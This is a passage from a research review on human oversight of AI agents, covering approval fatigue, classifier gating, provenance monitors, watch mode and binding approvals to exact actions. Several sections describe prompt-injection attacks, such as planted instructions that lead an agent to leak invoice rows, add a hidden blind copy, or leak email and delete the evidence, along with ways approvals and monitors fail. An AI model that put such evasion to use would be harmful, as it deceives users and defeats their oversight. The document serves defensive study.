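Laboratory studies had given much higher rates for identity warnings, 90% or more for some older browsers. In one of them, 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Wang and colleagues still write that users click through more than 90% of these warnings, and use this as a parallel for agents. The field data don't support that number. The parallel is also weak because a browser warning is an exception that tells the user to stop, while an agent's approval request usually concerns something harmless that the user has just asked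 for, and may follow dozens of others that afternoon.

### How attention fades

The browser data show slight signs of habituation, the decline in response to a repeated stimulus. Chrome users clicked through the most common identity error 82% of the time, and about half did so within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through a rarer error, for expired certificates, 57% of the time, and about half did so within 2.7 seconds.

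*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to look for habituation, and found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time a person saw a warning. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) scanned 15 people once a day over a five-day working week and tracked their eye movements at the same time. Each person saw 20 unchanging warnings four times a day, and 20 others whose appearance changed. The changes were a warning symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow.

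Attention to the unchanging warnings fell sharply after the first viewing and kept falling through the week, though it partly recovered overnight. The changing warnings held attention better on all five days. The researchers concluded that habituation is an automatic brain response, not carelessness, which would explain why telling people to pay attention doesn't help much. But the participants were looking at pictures in a scanner, so the study couldn't show what people do when a real decision depends on the warning.

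A later experiment came closer to ordinary use. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw permission warnings. By the end, nearly 80% of the people who saw changing warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those whose warnings always looked the same, according to Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*.

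One of the earlier studies that Vance and colleagues review is especially similar to agent approvals, where a familiar box appears with new text each time. Participants saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

Changing the dialog's frame is an easy countermeasure, but it only gets people to look and doesn't help them understand a shell command or a list of form fields. It could also make fake requests harder to recognize, since users would no longer know exactly what a real one looks like.

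### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on approvals for agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can run commands on a developer's computer, and until August it asked by default before doing so. In the new default mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

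To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous.

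The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
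| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming.

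The testers also got worse over time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but it may not be the only cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was randomized, so the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have arrived with the habit of approving requests, or they may not have worked out what the command would do.

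The 13.6% rate may not hold for developers in general. The testers weren't protecting their own code and had nothing to lose, and the laboratory studies of browser warnings show that people click through more readily when nothing of theirs is at risk. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but nearly all of those requests are probably harmless.

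Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing the classifier as the new default. Anthropic describes the test commands as clearly dangerous, the kind the classifier is meant to stop. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic strengthened it.

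Still, developers would have to be more than six times as careful with their own code to match the classifier's 89%. The exact rate may not carry over to other settings, but the experiment is good evidence that a long series of routine approvals is not a strong safeguard.

### A harmless step that completes a forbidden task

The testers could have spotted the danger because it was in the command itself. In other cases, a request looks harmless but is forbidden because of what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call these cases cumulative violations and study them in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

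In the main example, the agent must reconcile a company's supplier invoices and report to the company's outside auditor, who is to receive "summary totals only". One of the documents, a note from a vendor, contains planted instructions.

| What the agent does | How it looks on its own | What it adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoices | Necessary for the task | The agent has the raw invoice rows |
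| Reads the vendor's note | Necessary for the task | The planted instructions reach the model |
| Copies the raw rows into report.csv | An ordinary working file | report.csv contains raw rows |
| Asks to send report.csv to the auditor | Permitted tool, approved recipient, unremarkable file name | Raw rows would leave the company |

The user sees a request only at the last step, and every detail in it is true and acceptable. A careful reader will approve it, because the problem is in the connection between the file, the rows it came from and a restriction the user stated at the beginning. Ana would be in the same position if she had told her agent to keep her address private and it asked to attach "donor-form.pdf", a file it had filled in from her profile.

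To catch such cases, software has to remember where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and ignores the agent's own account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

report.csv counts as a descendant of the raw rows even if the agent renames it or copies it repeatedly. A proper file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor can't rely on ancestry alone. It also has to consider whether the agent made the file by adding the rows up or merely by copying them. It then compares the effect of the pending action with the user's restriction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or unknown. It returns unknown when the record is incomplete, so that an action isn't treated as safe just because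 evidence is missing.

### Four ways to ask

The team then tested how best to present this evidence to a person. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were violations, some visible in the request itself and some cumulative.

The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the tool, the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but grouped the relevant ones. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor,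 and it highlighted the two log entries that supported this. It didn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction "summary totals only".

| Interface | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
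| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first interface to the last. People still approved 86% of the legitimate requests, so they weren't refusing everything. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts.

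The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the team estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the effect could be large, small or nil. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence stated, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They rated the two interfaces as about equally demanding. The time saved makes the statement worth using even if it prevents few mistakes.

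It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where one might have expected it to help most. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface, though a sample this small is only suggestive. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey a chain of several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

The study's results are better than they would be in daily use, for two reasons. First, half of the requests were violations, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment faced one bad request among dozens. Second, careful reading at 33 seconds per request would take about 28 minutes for 50 requests, twice as long as with short descriptions. Someone who has to answer 50 will probably stop reading, and so stop benefiting from the interface, long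 before the end.

The statement on the screen also depends on the monitor behind it. The monitor detected 107 of 120 test cases with violations. Without its record of where files came from, it found only 60% of the cumulative violations, down from 86%. Without the user's own restriction to compare against, it found 37.5% and raised more false alarms, because it couldn't infer what this user wanted to prevent from a general sense that financial data is sensitive. In another test, the monitor blocked violations and unknown cases itself, with no person involved. With two small language models as agents, runs that ended in a violation fell from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each, and each agent completed 4 fewer legitimate tasks. When the monitor received only part of the record, the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks, only 77%.

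### Rules that users write in advance

If answering requests one at a time is the weak point, users could instead decide once, beforehand, what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including answering email and travelling to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

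The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed 8 actions and asked the participant about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask | User's own rules |
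|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. Their difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but their difference from the second group did not. They blocked so little because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left only 26 that settled anything in advance. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

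That explains how the actions got through, but not why this group approved more of them. Part of the reason is that people who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the more permissive participants were left to answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all 245 actions went ahead, even with those blocked by a "never" rule included in the total, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, though participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

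Approving an overreaching action wasn't always a mistake. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would be glad of it. Self-contradiction is a better sign of trouble. Before the simulation, participants had said how they would want the agent to handle particular actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led the agent to request approval for an action to which the participant had earlier answered "never". Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

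The drawback of "ask" was clearest for private information. Both actions in that category went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 people who had to decide on every action. Choosing "ask" postponed the decision until the agent had a specific and plausible reason to offer. It must have looked like the cautious choice, because participants couldn't know what the agent would request.

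The categories were broad, which may have left people with little choice, since few users would forbid an agent to spend any money on a trip. Yan suggests narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. The session lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so it doesn't show how people would treat their rules after a month. The session was also too short to show the fatigue that long sessions produce, which may be why the group that answered all 18 requests did best.

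### What a request should contain

Suppose Ana's agent has ticked the monthly box and is about to press the button. A conventional request would read "Allow the agent to click Donate?" Ana wants to donate, so she will say yes. A request based on these experiments would read more like this:

> You asked for a single gift of 50. This form will charge you 50 every month, or 600 a year, until you cancel. It will also give the charity your home address.

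The dialog repeats the user's instruction, gives the exact amount and data, and states what will happen. The evidence is strongest for exact details, which reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43% in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The Android survey shows what people imagine when a broad heading replaces those details. Nobody has tested the effect of restating the instruction on its own, because the interface that introduced this feature also introduced the full log. But the instruction is easy to include, and in the invoice case a reviewer can't recognize the violation without it. Stating the consequence at least saves time.

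None of this will help if the request is one of fifty. Asking rarely has the broadest support, from brain scans, browser data and Anthropic's experiment. However, these mostly compare more and less frequent messages, and don't test an agent that asks only once or twice a day. To ask that rarely, the harness needs firm rules or a classifier to settle the ordinary cases, and a good way to choose what reaches the user. Passing on only what the classifier couldn't decide, as raw commands in the usual box, would leave people with the cases they are worst at. Payments, new recipients and anything that conflicts with the user's stated instructions are better candidates, because Ana has information about them that the software lacks.

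## Experiments on people watching an agent work

An approval request needs the user's attention at one moment. Some products also ask the user to watch the agent work, at least on sites where a mistake would be serious. A user who is watching might catch errors that no approval request mentions, such as a wrong date or an extra item in the basket. Researchers have tested how much people catch, both while an agent works and when they review a finished run.

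### Watch mode and takeover

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, in January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes two ways of involving the user besides confirmations. In takeover mode, Operator hands the browser to the user for steps such as entering a password or card number, and takes no screenshots of what they enter. Watch mode requires the user to supervise Operator on sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator pauses on these sites if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. A message then offers two options, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

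Takeover keeps the password from the model because the user does that step alone. It doesn't limit what the agent does in the account afterwards. Watch mode addresses the second of the four conditions, that the user looked, but an open page and recent activity show only that somebody is there. Ana could keep the agent running by nudging the mouse while she talks on the phone.

In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The system card gives no comparable figure for watch mode, which it describes as one of several "speed bumps" for attackers. OpenAI also advertised that Operator could run several tasks at once, which makes it hard for a user to watch any of them closely.

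In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which kept watch mode and takeover. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes a similar safeguard in a full browser, where the agent pauses on sites such as banks to make sure the user is watching. Willison objected that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully at all times.

OpenAI has since discontinued ChatGPT agent, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* now sends users to ChatGPT Work, which has a cloud browser. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser did not accept passwords or complete payments, and it stopped the task if a site required either. By August it could hand control to the user for some logins, though the reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* sometimes found the interface frozen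 when it requested a takeover. By default, the browser asks before using a website, and it asks separately about consequential actions. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a confirmation that appears immediately before the app sends sensitive information, even if the user approved the whole task earlier. These newer safeguards depend less on continuous attention because they need the user at particular moments.

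People who use agents a lot seem to watch them very little. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft. Most never followed an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others only glanced at it. They gave the agent small tasks and reviewed the results. One developer said that correcting an agent partway through rarely got it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Starting again works for code, because a developer can discard a draft, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

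### Supervising an agent on manipulative sites

Dark patterns are interface designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervision helps against them. They built 16 websites in the style of popular shops, social networks and video services, each with a different dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight. None of the participants knew the study was about manipulation.

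The supervisors watched recordings that they could pause, so nobody had to react to a live agent before it pressed a button. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as an objection.

The paper reports that people avoided manipulation more often under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show an improvement in only 10. Results were tied at 100% in four tasks and worse under supervision in two. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person can change it by nine points.

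Operator itself probably accounts for part of the improvement. When the team had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Separating these two groups gives a clearer picture:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Setting chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
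| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 70–100% | 91–100% |

When the outcome depended on the person, supervision still helped in four cases out of five, but more than half of the supervisors failed to avoid two of the patterns. The large gain on settings chosen in advance is encouraging for Ana, whose charity might have ticked the monthly box for her, but supervision would help her only if she could see the box.

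Supervisors did better mainly because they were cautious. They often ended the task at the first surprise, such as Operator not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they hadn't identified. Ending a task had no downside for them in the experiment, but someone who needs a train ticket that night would be less willing to stop.

### Attention follows the agent

The same people noticed less of the page when they supervised Operator. They reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Four participants said they had focused only on the product Operator chose, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." One of the first four accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, then later returned to the website and realized the bags might be too small.

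Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. The study may have exaggerated the effect by using recordings, in which viewers can't scroll down or open another tab. But people watching a live agent usually leave the page alone too, since scrolling might interfere with the agent's work.

The display also divided people's attention between a panel showing the agent's plan in text and another showing the browser. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which took their attention away from the page. Some followed only the text, so they relied on its description of the agent's work.

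### Confidence without detection

Programming makes it easier to measure what a reviewer misses, because researchers can plant a known defect and check whether it is still there at the end. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some said they approved steps without following them, and one watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Several didn't realize how little they had checked until something went visibly wrong, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

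The team then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, which was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee the code was correct.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort, as these figures show:

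| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two people fixed a defect in other ways, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking the right thing. Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. Neither check would reveal the missing refunds, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error immediately. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

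A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for watch mode, because users of an agent that is usually right see many successes between errors.

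The results may carry over to browsing in one respect, because a passed check, like the thank-you page on Ana's charity site, confirms that something went through without showing whether it was what the user wanted. In other respects, browsing is harder to supervise, since Ana has no code to inspect and can't rerun a payment with test data.

### Measuring whether someone is paying attention

A product could try to measure users' attention instead of assuming that an open page means someone is supervising. Participants in the programming study wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data. Neither device gave a reliable sign of who would find a defect. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect rested their gaze on fewer points per minute than those who missed it, but the difference was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect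 and missed the other.

Time was a better indicator of whether people fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A watch mode that treats a lack of input as inattention could therefore interrupt the users who are reading most carefully.

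### Clearer displays of an agent's steps

People might catch more if the agent's work were easier to follow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

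In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two people realized this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

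The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer. People recognized wrong answers in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between displays, so some of this gap may come from their difficulty. But the participants' explanations suggest that the display mattered too. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which can be true even when the agent carried out a step badly.

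In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record of steps and compared this version with the original display. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

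The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. The new display saved time, but it didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

One likely reason is that the display put a green tick next to every requirement the agent reported as met, even when the agent was wrong. The participants could also search the web themselves, and many redid the task, so they may have caught more errors than someone who just wants a quick answer. The study used real browsing tasks, so it is more relevant to Ana than the programming study, but most of the tasks involved finding information rather than changing anything in the user's accounts.

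### When an attacker controls what the agent reports

In all of these studies, the agent's errors were accidental or caused by a manipulative page. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. Each of the 303 participants worked with chat-based agents on three of nine simulated tasks. A recruitment agent followed a note hidden in a CV, a travel agent inflated a competitor's prices, and an email agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence.

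People saw one of three kinds of warning. When the team asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, "yes" or "unsure" was the answer from 8.6% of those who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response, and 25% of those who saw an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack, a figure that appears to come from the disclaimer group.

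These percentages may be unreliable because the paper describes groups of about 100 people each in its methods but reports groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower rates may be per task rather than per person. Its claim that technical experts did worse is based on roughly 5 of 69 experts and 11 of 114 others noticing an attack in the disclaimer group, which is too few to establish much. The finding that few people noticed attacks overall is more convincing, especially since even "unsure" answers counted as noticing.

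The alerts helped most where people could easily check the result. Detection rose from 10% to 50% for a web search and from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9% to 15% for email. Users could read a bad cover letter on the screen, but the leaked email was gone by the time they might have looked for it. Some people who missed the attack trusted the system more because they took the alerts as a sign that it was protecting them.

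The tasks ran in a chat window with a simulated mailbox and files, so the exact rates may not apply to a browser where the user can see each page. But a browser agent that reports its progress in a side panel raises the same problem, because the user may read the report instead of the page.

### What the agent's path leaves out

These results have a common cause. A live view or a list of steps shows only what the agent did and the parts of the page it brought into view, so users can't see what it skipped. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent collected recipes without scrolling to a section whose heading was already on the screen. Its record could be accurate at every step and still give no sign of the missing recipes. The shoppers who never saw the other products had the same difficulty, as did the programmers whose code had no rule for refunds.

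A watcher can catch an omission only if they have their own idea of what the complete job involves. People often delegate a task because they don't want to work that out. Ana would suspect a tick in the monthly box below the window's edge only if she knew there might be something further down.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that displays should also show what the agent did not do, including dead ends, information it couldn't find and choices it made without asking. Their specification did some of this, and one participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had failed to find. But such a list comes from the agent's own record, so it omits any assumption the agent didn't record.

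A form is an easier case than the open web because it has a limited number of fields. The harness could list every field the agent changed and mark those that were never on the screen, without relying on what the agent reports. For Ana, that list would contain the monthly box and her address. The harness can't make a comparable list of the shops an agent never visited or the cheaper ticket it didn't look for, so in those cases the user still has to know what to ask.

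## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

Ana could read every word of an approval request and still approve the wrong thing, because the request may be false or the amount may change after she taps "Approve". In both cases, the agent does something other than what the screen showed, so the fourth condition for her view to protect her fails. Clearer wording and fewer requests would not help with either problem.

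Effect binding guards against changes after approval by making an approval valid only for the exact action, with all its details, that the user approved. Trusted rendering guards against false descriptions by having code the agent can't influence write the request from the action itself. Each is weak without the other. Binding an approval to a payment of 5,000 doesn't protect a user whose approval request showed 50. Even if the request is accurate, the agent could use the approval for something else unless it is bound to the action shown.

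### What you see is what you sign

Both ideas come from work on digital signatures. A person's device signs a document by computing a number from the document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign that document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. But people read documents on a screen, and a dishonest program could display one document while the device signs another.

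According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the security company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "What You See Is What You Sign" in 1998. It means that the signer's display must be authentic and that they must be able to sign only a document nobody has tampered with. Gyrus applies a similar principle to outgoing messages by comparing them with the text on the screen.

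In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong" because signers see only one of many possible representations of the bits they sign. A payment could appear as "50 to the charity" or as a long string of digits, and both would be faithful. The display must therefore be understandable to the signer as well as faithful, and two different documents must never look the same.

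### A payment code for one amount and one payee

European payment law applies the principle to online payments. An ordinary one-time code, such as six digits from an app, shows that the payer has their phone, but a fraudster who obtains it can use it for any payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's 2018 technical rules for payments, therefore requires "dynamic linking". The payer must know the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and the payment company may accept the code only for that amount and payee. If Ana approves 50 for the charity, her code won't work for a payment of 500 or a payment to anyone else.

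The rules don't prescribe a technology. Acceptable methods include one-time passwords and digital signatures (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The EU is now replacing its current payment laws, and the Council adopted its position on the new laws on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

When a company pays many people at once, the code must be specific to the total and to all the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority pointed out that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Such batches are a harder case because no payer will read the whole list, even though a computer can link a code to thousands of payees as easily as to one.

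Dynamic linking also covers only the amount and the payee, so it would not stop the charity's form from sending Ana's home address with the payment.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit had kept the money in a cold wallet, which is normally disconnected from the internet, and at least three people had to approve each transaction.

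*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack. Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page's code. The page still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the page sent a different transaction to be signed, one that gave the attackers control of the wallet. It then restored the original transaction for the next signer to review.

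The signers believed they were approving a routine top-up of a wallet that Bybit kept online, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that having several signers didn't help because they all used the same compromised page.

In this theft, the display failed but effect binding worked. The signatures were valid, and the wallet ran exactly the transaction that the signers' keys had signed.

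The signers had a second chance to notice the change, because their signing wallets received the altered transaction and not the one on the page. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered requests would have looked in a common wallet program, and found that both consisted largely of unreadable data. The most important difference was in a field for the type of operation, and Bybit had legitimately used the suspicious type before. Some hardware wallets can't show such a message, so their owners have to sign without seeing it. Lioy and colleagues had identified the underlying problem, which is that a faithful display gives no protection if the signer can't tell what it means.

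Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, so that every request could appear in plain words. They also suggest an independent service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. Safe{Wallet} has since started checking that a proposed transaction matches its signature.

### From the agent's request to the user's signature

At Bybit, attackers had to break into a trusted company to control what the signers read. An agent often has that control already because it writes its own approval requests. Anyone who takes over the agent through prompt injection can also write the description the user sees.

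*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test for an approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The paper also notes that researchers have found released agent products that ran something other than what the user had approved.

They built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to meet the test. It puts a program called a gateway on a separate computer, between the agent and anything it could use to do harm, such as a mail server or a payment service. An action that needs approval goes through these steps:

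1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants, with all its details. It may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form, Δ. For example, it puts email addresses in lower case and writes file locations out in full, so that one action can't appear in several disguises. The agent's explanation is not part of Δ.
3. The gateway computes a digest, *h* = H(Δ), where H is a standard function that turns any input into a short fingerprint. Adding one recipient to an email produces a completely different digest.
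4. The gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The gateway draws an approval card from Δ and sends it directly to the user's phone.
6. If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge with a passkey, a secret key that never leaves it:

   *c* = H(*h*, reference number, random number, *g*)

Here *g* is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time, and is otherwise empty.
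7. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used, and runs the stored Δ. If the agent has meanwhile sent different details, the gateway refuses.

The agent can't substitute another action after approval, because the gateway runs its own copy of the approved action. The software adds only a few milliseconds per step, so nearly all the delay comes from the person reading.

Kodathala and colleagues don't present these parts as new. Google's protocol for payments by agents and a design from Microsoft already tie approvals to exact actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a team that learned the same lessons by trial and error. Its first version checked only the agent's stated intention, so an agent could get approval for one action and run another. A later version, which allowed an approval to be used twice, blocked 77.8% of attempts in testing.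 That rose to 100% once each approval could be used only once.

### A blind-copied email

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent prepares that email but adds a blind copy to an address an attacker controls. What the agent says about the email is accurate, but it leaves out the blind copy.

| | Request written by the agent | Card drawn from the action |
|---|---|---|
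| Recipients | The boss | The boss and a second address |
| Warning | None | Two recipients |
| Subject | Weekly report | Weekly report |
| Agent's explanation | Is the whole request | In a separate box marked as untrusted |
| Decisions by 15 language models | 15 approved | 15 refused |

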